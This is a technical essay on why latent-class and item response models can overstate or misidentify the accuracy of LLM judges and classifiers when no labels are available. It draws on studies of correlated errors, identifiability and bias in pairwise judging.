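A latent-class model sorts items into two classes so that, within each class, the verdicts look independent. Evaluators treat these classes as the true labels. In *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers?*, Spencer (2008) builds on a result from Uebersax (1988) to show what happens when the classes differ from the true labels.

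Suppose an answer's true label affects the judges' verdicts only by changing whether the answer looks acceptable. The model's classes will then be "looks acceptable" and "looks unacceptable".

1. Some truly acceptable answers look acceptable and others do not. A judge's real sensitivity is a weighted average of its acceptance rates for the two groups.
2. The model's estimate of sensitivity is the acceptance rate for answers that look acceptable.
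3. If the judge accepts those answers at least as often as the others, the weighted average cannot be higher than the estimate.

The same argument applies to specificity, so the model either overstates both figures or estimates both correctly. For example, if an answer's looks match its label 75% of the time in each class, judges with estimated accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% have true accuracies of 70%, 65% and 60%. Adding judges would not reveal the error, because verdicts that are independent given an answer's looks pass every test of independence.

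Spencer compares the model's estimates with the truth in two datasets. The first is a set of hearing tests on 666 people, which Pepe and Janes analyzed. The second is a survey in which Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau asked 954 University of Maryland graduates in three different ways about bad grades and checked the replies against the registrar's records.

| | False positives, actual | False positives, estimated | False negatives, actual | False negatives, estimated |
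|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing test 1 | 40.1% | 12.9% | 33.6% | 15.9% |
| Hearing test 2 | 36.0% | 13.3% | 37.5% | 23.8% |
| Hearing test 3 | 53.7% | 31.2% | 24.9% | 10.2% |
| "Ever received a D or F?" | 2.9% | 2.5% | 26.2% | 2.1% |
| "Ever received an unsatisfactory or failing grade?" | 1.8% | 1.2% | 59.0% | 45.1% |
| "What was your worst grade?" | 2.9% | 3.2% | 25.0% | 1.2% |

Eleven of the twelve estimates are too low, and the exception is off by only 0.3 points. In the survey, about a quarter of the graduates with a bad grade did not admit to it when asked about a D or F, but the model estimated 2%. Presumably many of them denied it consistently, so their answers looked like those of graduates without a bad grade.

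Spencer's result need not hold if the true label still affects the verdicts within a class. Spencer thinks this is plausible in criminal trials, where the strength of the evidence varies from case to case. Gastwirth and Sinclair had applied Hui and Walter's method to 411 trials, treating judge and jury as the two tests and burglary and auto theft cases as the two populations. They estimated that judges never found an innocent defendant guilty, but the standard error of that estimate was 40 percentage points. The true label was also open to dispute, because a defendant may have committed a crime that the evidence does not prove.

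### Testing for dependence

With four or more judges, the evaluator can in principle use the spare frequencies to test for independence. A goodness-of-fit test compares the observed count of each verdict pattern with the count the fitted model predicts. A residual correlation plot makes the comparison for each pair of judges, which should also show which judges share errors.

In *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*, van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues (2016) simulated data modelled on three real studies. They found that goodness-of-fit tests lacked the power to detect relevant violations at sample sizes typical of such studies. The standard tests were also unreliable when many verdict patterns were rare. In that case, simulating new data from the fitted model helped by showing how much misfit chance alone would produce.

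A larger simulation found that the tools often identify the wrong judges. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated results for four tests, where tests 1 and 2 shared errors among people with the disease. They varied sample size, prevalence, test accuracy and strength of dependence across 504 settings, created 1,000 datasets for each, and fitted a model that assumed independence.

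| Share of datasets in which the tool flagged | Residual correlations | Goodness of fit (*G*²) | Goodness of fit (χ²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any misfit | 74.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% |
| Tests 1 and 2, which shared errors | 12.1% | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| Tests 3 and 4, which did not | 64.9% | 49.7% | 49.5% |

One setting shows why. All four tests had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and half the people had the disease. Independent tests would have agreed on 82% of the people, but shared errors raised the agreement between tests 1 and 2 to 87%. The product rule from the three-judge calculation shows roughly what follows:

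1. Without shared errors, an agreement rate of 87% requires tests 1 and 2 to be about 93% accurate.
2. These tests agree with tests 3 and 4 on only 82% of the people, so tests 3 and 4 must be about 87% accurate.
3. Two such tests should agree with each other on about 78% of the people. The observed rate is 82%, so tests 3 and 4 seem to agree too often.

The fitted model gave 79% for tests 3 and 4 and was within a percentage point for every other pair. In this setting, the residual correlations flagged tests 3 and 4, which did not share errors, in 99.9% of datasets, and flagged the pair that did share errors in 0.1%. An evaluator who then added a dependence term for tests 3 and 4 would have corrected the wrong part of the model.

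Larger samples made the misdirection worse. Across all the settings, residual correlations flagged tests 3 and 4 in 47% of datasets with 500 people and in 80% of those with 5,000. The model overstated the sensitivity of tests 1 and 2 by a median of 9 percentage points, and by about 40 points or more in the worst 2.5% of datasets. Its 95% intervals for these sensitivities contained the true value only 18% of the time. With 5,000 people, that fell to 5% because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

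The tools did work in some settings. When tests 3 and 4 were 90% accurate and tests 1 and 2 were 60% accurate, the residual correlations always flagged the right pair, and the estimates were unbiased. Okkaoglu and colleagues suggest that the model tends to fit whichever pair agrees most, which here was tests 3 and 4, the accurate and independent pair. An evaluator with no labels cannot assume that the judges who agree most are accurate and independent.

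The latent class model can also be wrong about the number of classes. In *On the robustness of latent class models for diagnostic testing*, Schofield, Maze and colleagues (2021) studied this problem using rapid tests for leptospirosis, a bacterial infection, in Tanzania. They fitted the usual model with two classes, infected and uninfected, to cases where there were more than two. Departures from the two-class assumption that were too small for goodness-of-fit procedures to detect routinely could still substantially bias the estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. A model's answers could also include a third class, such as fluent answers with one well-hidden mistake. If most judges accept these, a two-class model may count them as acceptable.

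### Modelling the dependence

Including shared errors in the model is the obvious remedy, but it adds unknowns. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, point out that with the extra terms the data may no longer contain enough information for a unique estimate. If every pair of judges can share errors to a different extent in each class, the model needs two more unknowns per pair.

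| Judges | Unknowns if every pair may share errors | Free frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 7 |
| 4 | 21 | 15 |
| 5 | 31 | 31 |
| 6 | 43 | 63 |

Six judges seem to be more than enough only because this model assumes that judges share errors only in pairs, with no separate tendency for three or more to fail together. If we drop that assumption too, *R* judges give 2^(*R*+1) − 1 unknowns and only 2^*R* − 1 free frequencies. The shortfall is 2^*R*, so it doubles with every judge added.

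The evaluator must therefore choose a form of dependence, and the data may not show which form is right. *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models* (Albert and Dodd, 2004) demonstrated this with large-sample theory, simulations and real data. Misspecifying the dependence could bias estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. With only a few tests, comparing model fit might not distinguish one dependence structure from another.

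A constructed example with ten judges shows how two models can fit the data equally well but give different estimates of accuracy. On 80% of the answers, each judge is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. On the remaining 20%, all ten judges always give the same verdict. In both groups, half the answers are acceptable.

- If the remaining answers are easy, all ten judges are right on them, and each judge's overall accuracy is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 84%.
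- If they are traps, all ten judges are wrong on them, and each judge's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%.

The verdicts are identical in the two cases, so the evaluator cannot use them to tell easy answers from traps. The evaluator can detect some dependence, because the judges are unanimous on 29% of the answers, whereas independent judges with the same pairwise agreement would be unanimous on about 20%. Adding more judges of the same kind would not help distinguish the cases, because they would join the unanimous verdict in both. Under the independence model, each judge's estimated accuracy is 85%, which is almost right if the answers are easy and 21 points too high if they are traps.

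Real models of dependence differ in less obvious ways, and they are hard to tell apart even with more than a handful of tests. *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on diagnosing the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that the two main forms of dependence are typically very difficult to distinguish statistically with ten or fewer tests. It adds that studies rarely have as many as ten, and proposes establishing the true diagnosis for some patients.

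A model can reproduce the correlations well and still give the wrong accuracies. *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* (2025) compares a restrictive model, the latent trait model, with one that allows any pattern of correlations. When the restrictive model's assumptions held, its 95% intervals usually contained the true values more than 98% of the time. When the correlations were more varied, the intervals contained the true values less than 50% of the time with 3,000 people, and this got worse as the sample grew. In many of these cases, the restrictive model estimated the correlations at least as well as the flexible model but estimated accuracy less well. The same parameters determined both, so improving one could distort the other.

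### What helps, and under which conditions

Some researchers defend the independence assumption. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, a study of ways to identify a variant of the p53 gene, cites work in which the assumption was reasonable or violating it did little harm. It also notes that, with more than three tests, researchers can add correlation terms and see whether the fit improves. The study found no convincing evidence of correlated errors, but this is modest support given how often such checks fail. A better argument, based on how the tests work rather than on the fit, is that different laboratory methods have less reason to fail on the same sample.

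In *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) recommend allowing for dependence between tests when unsure whether it exists. They simulated five tests on 500 people. In different scenarios, four of the tests shared errors among the infected, the uninfected, both groups or neither. Assuming independence in a group where errors were shared gave biased estimates, while allowing for dependence in both groups reduced precision only slightly, even when no errors were shared. The advice is sensible, but the simulation favored the more general model because the researchers generated the shared errors with the same kind of random effect that the model contains.

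Knowing which tests share errors improves the estimates considerably. *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, published in July 2026, adds a term for each pair of tests that might be dependent within a class. In simulations based on tests for HIV, visceral leishmaniasis, childhood tuberculosis and melioidosis, models with the correct pairs did much better than the independence model, though their performance varied. Researchers can use biology to identify likely pairs. Of four tests for visceral leishmaniasis, two detect antibodies, so both depend on how many antibodies the patient has produced. The other two are more likely to be positive when many parasites are circulating.

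For cases where nobody knows which pairs are correlated, the researchers included every pair and used shrinkage priors, which pull weakly supported terms towards zero. This worked reasonably well if only people with the disease had correlated results. With more complex dependence, the fitting procedure often failed to settle on an answer.

Large panels can sometimes reveal the structure by themselves. Jaffe and colleagues, in their work on dependent classifiers, assume that classifiers fall into groups and that each group follows its own hidden "teacher". Members of a group share the teacher's mistakes, but the teachers' errors are independent given the label. The method looks for groups in the covariances between verdicts. Write *r*ᵢⱼ for the covariance of classifiers *i* and *j*. If four classifiers *i*, *j*, *k* and *l* all come from different groups, then

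*r*ᵢⱼ*r*ₖₗ − *r*ᵢₗ*r*ₖⱼ = 0

If *i* and *j* share a teacher and the other two do not, the difference is generally not zero. The method adds up the size of this difference over many choices of *k* and *l*, and a large total suggests that *i* and *j* belong in the same group. The researchers applied it to a competition for detecting DNA mutations, with more than 100 classifiers and more than 100,000 cases. On a dataset with published labels, the groups they found without using those labels resembled the real pattern of shared errors.

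The method needs classifiers that clearly beat chance, strong dependence within groups, and enough groups. The researchers' guarantee for groups of equal size guarantees nothing when there are three or fewer. The most troubling case is a single group, in which every judge follows the same fallible teacher. The verdicts are then independent given the teacher's opinion, just as independent judges' verdicts are given the true label. The evaluator would find no sign of dependence and would measure how well each judge follows the teacher instead of its accuracy.

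### How often language models make the same mistake

The consistency floor can prove without labels that two models share some errors, but counting them requires labels. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. They used answers from two public leaderboards, HELM and one run by Hugging Face.

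| | Helm | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, average over pairs | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if models chose wrong options at random | 33% | 13% |

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on more wrong answers. So did pairs of more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for whether the models shared a company. Two Helm models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

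Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, even to unrelated test takers. The measure also covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how often they fail together. For yes/no verdicts it would always be 100%, because two wrong judges must give the same verdict.

When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for grading others, the scores overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied the key, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct. The scores understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their correct answers counted as wrong wherever the key was wrong.

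### How many independent votes a panel is worth

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often every model on a panel gets the same item wrong. Nine models from seven families read 1,000 pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct.

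The effective number of votes is the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as much as the panel's. If *k* judges' errors have the same variance σ² and every two judges' errors have correlation φ, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (*k* − 1)φ)/*k*. For *n* independent judges it is σ²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives *n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ), the formula that Zhang and Martinez used for repeated verdicts from one model. Kohli applied it as follows:

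1. For each judge, write 1 for every item on which its verdict differs from the label and 0 for every other item.
2. Calculate the correlation between these lists for all 36 pairs of judges. The average was 0.391.
3. Put the average into the formula: 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

Step 1 requires labels. With an average correlation of 0.391, even an unlimited number of judges would count as only 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes.

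All nine judges were right on 290 of the 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51. If their errors had been independent, we would expect all nine to be wrong on fewer than one item. On 29 of those 51 items, they all gave the same wrong answer, so 9.1% of their 319 unanimous answers were wrong.

Majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, about the same as the best single judge at 71.8%. In simulations where the judges had the same error patterns but voted independently, the majority was right on about 94%. The simulations allowed for some items being harder than others, using disagreement among the human annotators to measure difficulty. Differences in difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap, although human disagreement may not show which items are hard for models.

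Dawid and Skene's algorithm did not make up for the shared errors. Its combined verdicts were right on 70.7% of the MNLI items, slightly worse than majority vote. On AlphaNLI, a dataset about choosing the more plausible explanation, it did slightly better than majority vote, at 89.5% compared with 88.7%. The best single judge got 91.2% there, but identifying the best judge requires labels.

Choosing judges from different companies did not help much either. The average error correlation was about 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for the rest. The three most correlated pairs each combined judges from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An evaluator who used company names to guess which judges' errors were correlated would have missed these pairs. Changing the wording of the prompt had almost no effect, and asking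 for step-by-step reasoning lowered the effective number of votes to 1.94.

Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, since at least 80% of the annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 items. But the panel was worth only 2.67 independent votes even on those 179, and only 1.99 on RewardBench, a benchmark with fixed correct answers about which of two responses is better. Ambiguity therefore explains only a small part of the result. Several of the nine models, such as GPT-4o, are now old, but Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to share more errors, so there is little reason to expect newer models to be more independent.

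The effective number of votes measures how much averaging reduces variation, and it can be a poor guide to how well majority vote works. In the shared-error world of the running example, the error correlations are 0.38, 0.19 and 0.10, with an average of 0.22. The three judges therefore count as 2.08 votes, yet majority vote is less accurate than any one of them. It fails whenever at least two judges are wrong on the same answer, which happens on 41% of the answers. In the independent world, the same verdicts count as three full votes.

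## What item response models can say about ability, difficulty and bias

Judges can make the same mistakes because some items are hard for everyone. A latent-class model with conditional independence cannot account for this because it gives each judge a single error rate for all the items in a class. Item response models give every item its own difficulty. Psychometricians built them to compare people who had taken different exams, and evaluators now fit them to the answers of language models. Standard item response models describe a table of right and wrong answers, so someone must already have marked the answers against a key.

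### Three models of a right answer

Write η for a test taker's ability and β for an item's difficulty. In the Rasch model, the simplest of the family, the chance of a right answer depends only on the difference between the two:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(η − β)))

A test taker whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) by *e*, or about 2.72.

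Some items separate strong from weak test takers better than others do. The two-parameter model therefore gives each item a discrimination λ, which sets how steeply the chance rises with ability:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−λ(η − β)))

On a multiple-choice test, even someone who knows nothing will sometimes pick the right option. The three-parameter model allows for this with a floor *g*, called the guessing parameter:

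P(right) = *g* + (1 − *g*) / (1 + *e*^(−λ(η − β)))

Paganin, Paciorek and colleagues state the assumptions behind these formulas in *Computational strategies and estimation performance with Bayesian semiparametric Item Response Theory models* (2021). A single number describes each test taker's ability, so a language model that is good at law and bad at chemistry does not fit. Once that number is fixed, a right answer to one item gives no information about the answer to another. Psychometricians call this local independence, which is conditional independence given ability instead of the label. Two questions about the same passage can violate it. Different test takers must also answer independently of one another, which is again doubtful for language models.

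### A scale with no natural zero or unit

The probabilities depend on ability and difficulty only through λ(η − β), and several changes to the three parameters leave that product alone:

- Adding *k* to every ability and difficulty: λ((η + *k*) − (β + *k*)) = λ(η − β).
- Multiplying every ability and difficulty by *s* and dividing every discrimination by *s*: (λ/*s*)(*s*η − *s*β) = λ(η − β).
- Reversing the sign of all three: (−λ)(−η + β) = λ(η − β).

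Suppose test takers A and B answer one easy item and one hard item. The columns below describe them in four ways.

| | Original | Add 5 | Double | Reflect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability of A | 1 | 6 | 2 | −1 |
| Ability of B | −1 | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| Difficulty of the easy item | −1 | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| Difficulty of the hard item | 1 | 6 | 2 | −1 |
| Discrimination of both items | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |

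In all four columns, A has an 88% chance on the easy item and 50% on the hard one, while B has 50% and 12%, so no number of answers could distinguish the columns. A's odds are 7.4 times B's on each item in every column, so the answers can establish that ratio, but they can't establish that A's ability is 1.

Analysts settle the matter by convention. Paganin and colleagues list the usual choices, such as giving abilities a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 and requiring positive discriminations, which rules out the last column. Political scientists often fix the positions of two legislators instead. Under the first convention, an ability of 0 is the average of whichever group the analysts used to set the scale. Choi (2026) points out in *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* that a teacher cannot learn from such a number what the person can do.

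Choi's alternative is a scale on which 0 means failing every task in a domain and 1 means mastering all of them. The ends of this scale have a meaning, but placing people on it still requires assumptions. In data from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, people with perfect scores were estimated at 67%, 75% or 100% of mastery, depending on the method. An ability estimate therefore cannot replace an accuracy figure. To predict accuracy on a new set of items, an evaluator also needs those items' parameters on the same scale.

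The answers also don't reveal what the scale measures. Political scientists fit a close relative of the two-parameter model to votes in the US Congress, where no vote is right or wrong and reflecting the scale swaps left and right. Seo, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *ℓ0-Regularized Item Response Theory Model for Robust Ideal Point Estimation*, note that a standard method ranked the progressive Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez as more conservative than 69% of House Democrats, because she had sometimes voted with Republicans when protesting against her own party. Adding a term for votes that break a legislator's usual pattern moved her estimate to the progressive wing. The researchers could recognize the first ranking as a mistake because they knew her views from other sources. An evaluator who ranks unfamiliar models may have no outside information to check the ranking against.

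### Why the guessing parameter is hard to determine

The floor *g* mainly affects the answers of test takers who are much too weak for an item, and an easy item may have hardly any such test takers. In *On the Identifiability of 3- and 4-Parameter Item Response Theory Models*, Noventa, Ye and colleagues review decades of problems with *g*. One early warning was that estimating it can "wreak havoc" with difficulty estimates. Another was that different combinations of difficulty, discrimination and guessing can produce almost the same curve over the sample's range of abilities.

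When all items have the same discrimination, the curves can be exactly the same. Maris and Bechger showed this in 2009, and a change of notation makes it easy to see. Take λ = 1 and write *A* for *e*^η and *D* for *e*^β. The chance of a right answer is then

P(right) = (*A* + *gD*) / (*A* + *D*)

Add an amount *r* to every *A*, subtract it from every *D*, and adjust each *g* so that *gD* also falls by *r*. The top and bottom of the fraction stay the same. Here is a case with *r* = 1:

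| | With guessing | Without guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Item 1: *D* and *g* | 4 and 25% | 3 and 0% |
| Item 2: *D* and *g* | 2 and 50% | 1 and 0% |
| Weaker test taker: *A* | 1 | 2 |
| Stronger test taker: *A* | 4 | 5 |

In both columns, the weaker test taker is right 40% of the time on item 1 and 67% on item 2, and the stronger one is right 62.5% and 83% of the time. But the stronger test taker's *A* is four times the weaker one's in the first column and two and a half times in the second. This ambiguity goes beyond the choice of zero and unit, because the size of the gap between two test takers depends on how much guessing the analyst assumes, and only their order stays the same.

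San Martín, Rolin and Castro (2013), in *Identification of the 1PL Model with Guessing Parameter*, proved that fixing one difficulty and one guessing parameter at zero removes the ambiguity when the abilities are unknown constants. The zero difficulty is a harmless convention, but the zero guessing parameter assumes that nobody could get the item right by luck. The evaluator therefore needs at least one such item, perhaps one that asks for a long number instead of a choice among options. If item 1 in the table really has a guessing floor of 25%, an evaluator who assumes a floor of zero will choose the wrong column.

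The full three-parameter model, which lets discriminations differ, caused a longer dispute. *On the Unidentifiability of the Fixed-Effects 3PL Model* (San Martín, González and Tuerlinckx, 2014) presented a theorem that the model's item parameters are not identified. Noventa and colleagues report that Wu corrected this in 2016. Apart from the usual shifting and stretching, the parameters are identified if there are at least four test takers with different abilities and two items with different discriminations. The change that worked in the table fails here because the two items would require different changes to the same abilities.

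Noventa and colleagues reach a similar condition for the more common approach, which treats abilities as draws from a distribution with a known shape. The condition appears to require at least four items, two of them with different discriminations. With *I* items, there are 2^*I* − 1 free frequencies and, after fixing the zero and unit of the ability scale, 3*I* unknowns. Three items give seven frequencies for nine unknowns, and four give 15 for 12.

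Items on real tests often have similar discriminations, which can bring a test close to the exception and make the estimates unstable even though the model is identified. There is also some doubt about what *g* measures. *The Use of an Identifiability-Based Strategy for the Interpretation of Parameters* derives each parameter's meaning from the answer frequencies that determine it, and finds that this changes the traditional interpretation of *g* as a guessing rate.

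Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran into a similar trade-off between other parameters in *CurveShift*, which tested whether language models released after September 2024 had improved on hard programming problems by more than their general progress would predict. They had results for 66 models on 1,055 problems. An extra gain on hard problems looks almost the same as a higher discrimination for those problems, and when the researchers estimated both, the sign of the gain depended on where the fitting procedure started. They therefore estimated abilities from the easy and medium problems alone and assumed a value for the discrimination of the hard ones. Under the assumption that hard problems discriminate no better than the others, the extra gain raises the success rate on them from roughly 18% to 25%.

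### Response curves of any shape

The S-shaped logistic curve is also an assumption. If an analyst instead accepts any curve that rises with ability, replacing every ability with its cube and redrawing the curves to match changes no probability. Choi and He (2023) point out in *Extended Asymptotic Identifiability of Nonparametric Item Response Models* that the same is true of any relabelling that keeps the abilities in order. Under this weaker assumption, the model can therefore give only a ranking of abilities.

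The theorem in He's paper fixes the labels by spreading abilities evenly between 0 and 1, so that an ability of 0.7 means being ahead of 70% of the test takers. Even then, two different sets of curves may fit the answers to a finite test equally well. The theorem shows that the largest difference between them shrinks to zero as the number of items grows without limit, provided the curves meet some conditions on smoothness and behavior at the extremes. It covers several popular models that an earlier result by Douglas excluded, including models with guessing. When analysts test a logistic model by comparing its curves with freely drawn ones, a gap on a short test may arise only because more than one set of curves fits the answers.

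Leaving the distribution of abilities unspecified makes identification require even more restrictions. In the equal-discrimination model with guessing, *Identification of the 1PL Model with Guessing Parameter* shows that fixing one difficulty and one guessing parameter at zero identifies the item parameters but not the distribution. Identifying both takes two further restrictions and infinitely many items. Analysts usually assume a normal distribution, which can hide real structure. Paganin and colleagues fitted a more flexible distribution to an international mathematics test and an English health survey, and found separate peaks in both that the normal model had not captured. The distribution of abilities in a panel made up of a few families of language models could easily have several peaks too.

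### Using the answers to audit the key

If most of an answer key is right, item response models can help find the wrong entries. On a sound item, stronger test takers match the key more often than weaker ones, so if they match it less often, the key may be wrong for that item.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) applies this idea to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, using answers from 114 models. Its four-parameter model has a ceiling as well as a floor. The ceiling is the chance that an arbitrarily strong model matches the key.

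1. They dropped items without a clear most popular answer, and 1,685 items on which all the generative models gave the same answer.
2. They estimated each model's ability from the items on which success roughly followed the models' overall ranking.
3. Holding the abilities fixed, they fitted each item twice, once with a ceiling of 100% and once with a ceiling of zero. With a ceiling of zero, the chance of matching the key falls as ability rises.
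4. They ranked the items by how much better the second fit was.

Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong keys. The second fit was better for 874 items, and 81% of these were mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. In one flagged item, the supposedly better answer stated that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings in Japan. Many errors came from mechanical rules for building benchmarks, and others had passed unnoticed from older datasets into newer ones.

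These percentages are measured against a fallible reference. To decide which keys were wrong, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 combine the judgments of several strong models. If strong models share a misconception, they will reject a correct key, the fit will flag the item, and the reference may confirm the flag. Land and Bikel acknowledge that a low ceiling can also mean that an item is ambiguous or too hard for the best models. The answers alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, so a flag justifies checking the item but doesn't prove that its key is wrong.

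Most of the signal for finding wrong labels comes from how often the ten strongest models disagree with the key. Ranking items by that rate gave 91.5% precision in the top 200. The fitted item response model ranks items more finely. It also showed that one reward model (a model trained to score answers), Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the detected wrong labels, while its peers agreed with 38%. Skywork may have been trained on the benchmark data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such benchmarks.

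### Inferring the key as well

An evaluator without a key does not know which answers to count as right, but for yes/no items, the two-parameter model narrows the possible keys. Reversing the key on one item reverses the sign of that item's discrimination. If the model holds and every discrimination must be positive, the evaluator cannot reverse the key on only some of the items.

Reversing the whole key is still possible. As with the label swap in the latent-class models, each test taker's ability becomes −η and each item's difficulty becomes −β, while the discriminations stay positive. Requiring positive discriminations ruled out the reflected scale when a key existed, but it can't rule out the reversed key, because the two keys mark opposite answers as correct. Each method for grading without a key therefore needs an assumption that links agreement to correctness.

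Cultural consensus theory makes that assumption openly. Romney, Weller and Batchelder developed it in the 1980s for anthropologists, who ask people about their culture and have no key to mark the answers with. It supposes that one shared set of answers exists, that people answer independently given those answers, and that each person knows a fixed share *K* of them and guesses the rest. On yes/no questions with unbiased guessing, a person is right with probability *K* + (1 − *K*)/2. Two people with shares *K*₁ and *K*₂ then agree at a rate *a* that satisfies

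2*a* − 1 = *K*₁*K*₂

This equation gave the judges in the running example accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%. On this reading, judge 1 knows 80% of the answers and gets half of the other 20% right by luck, while judges 2 and 3 know 60% and 40%. The theory then weights each person's answers by *K* to estimate the key.

Equating consensus with truth may be harmless for an anthropologist who is studying the shared belief itself. If people in a village agree that an illness is contagious, the estimated key correctly records what they believe. A doctor who used the same key to decide whom to isolate would also need the belief to be true. Similarly, an evaluator who wants to know whether answers meet an outside standard needs the key to be correct by that standard.

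*How to Grade a Test Without Knowing the Answers* (Bachrach et al., 2012) added item difficulty and multiple choice. In its model, the chance that a person knows the answer rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Someone who knows the answer gives it, and everyone else picks an option at random. The method estimates abilities, difficulties and the answer key together, so an answer counts for more when it comes from people who did well on other questions.

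The method can treat agreement as evidence because it assumes that people who don't know the answer guess at random. Two people who both guess among four options choose the same wrong one only 3/16 of the time, or about 19%, so when many people choose the same option, they probably know the answer. Tempting wrong answers undermine this inference, and the leaderboard results of Kim and colleagues show that language models share wrong answers much more often than random guessing would produce. If enough models chose the same wrong answer, the method would mark it as correct and raise its ability estimates for those models.

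Free text needs another approach because two good summaries rarely match word for word. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (Robertson, 2025) starts from peer prediction, which scores a response by how much information it carries about other people's responses. A language model classifies pairs of responses as true pairs, which belong together, or independent pairs. The score is the share of true pairs it classifies correctly minus the share of independent pairs it misclassifies as true. Averaging this score over all the other test takers gives each test taker a score *s* on each item.

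Robertson found that these scores roughly follow ability minus difficulty without any S-shaped curve. If they did so exactly, the gap between two test takers would be the same on every item:

*s*₁₁ − *s*₂₁ = *s*₁₂ − *s*₂₂

where the first subscript is the test taker and the second the item. The typical departure from this equality was between 0.08 and 0.15, on scores that run from −1 to 1. Converting the scores to log odds first made the departures several times larger. Because of this regularity, a third of the scores was enough to reproduce almost the same ranking of the test takers. The zero of the scale is still arbitrary, and Robertson fixes it by making the difficulties sum to zero.

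A clear pattern in the scores does not show that high scorers are accurate. Robertson checked this with test takers, some of whom had instructions to be faithful and others to distort or make little effort. The probability that a faithful test taker outscored a problematic one was 0.967 for medical summaries and 0.938 for translations, but only 0.646 for peer reviews of research papers (0.5 is chance). Peer prediction equates quality with information that several responses share, so it works when that information comes from the source text but fails when it comes from a common misreading or habit of style. An evaluator who had only the scores could not have known that they were less reliable for the peer reviews.

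### Taste and quality in pairwise comparisons

Many evaluators show a judge two answers and ask which is better. The Bradley-Terry model treats such a comparison as a Rasch item, with one answer's quality in the role of ability and the other's in the role of difficulty. Write σ(*z*) for 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)) and *q* for quality. Then

P(judge prefers answer 1) = σ(*q*₁ − *q*₂)

Language models often prefer longer or more elaborate answers even when the extra words add nothing. GPT-4o mini chose the elaborate version in every test pair with equal content in the experiments of Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* The natural remedy is to put this taste into the model and subtract it. Let *x* be 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, *w* the judge's taste for elaboration, and κ its preference for whichever answer comes first:

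P(judge prefers the first answer) = σ(*q*₁ − *q*₂ + *w*(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + κ)

Xu and colleagues prove that no set of comparisons can determine *w*. Choose any number δ, add δ*x* to the quality of every answer, and subtract δ from the taste. The expression inside σ, leaving out κ, becomes

(*q*₁ + δ*x*₁) − (*q*₂ + δ*x*₂) + (*w* − δ)(*x*₁ − *x*₂) = *q*₁ − *q*₂ + *w*(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

The δ terms all cancel, so every probability stays the same. Suppose a judge with no position preference picks an elaborate answer over a terse one 73% of the time. The expression must then equal 1, and at least three explanations are consistent with that value.

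| | Equally good | Elaborate one better | Terse one better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the elaborate answer minus the terse one | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Taste for elaboration | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding more answers does not help, because δ shifts all the elaborate ones by the same amount. Comparisons between two answers of the same style are unaffected, and comparisons across styles depend only on the sum of the quality difference and the style effect *w*. The evaluator can therefore estimate only each answer's apparent quality, *q* + *wx*, up to a constant.

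The evaluator can isolate the preference for first position, κ, by showing the same pair in both orders. Swapping the answers reverses the sign of every term except κ, so adding the two expressions leaves 2κ. Swapping does not isolate a preference for elaboration, because an answer is equally elaborate in either position.

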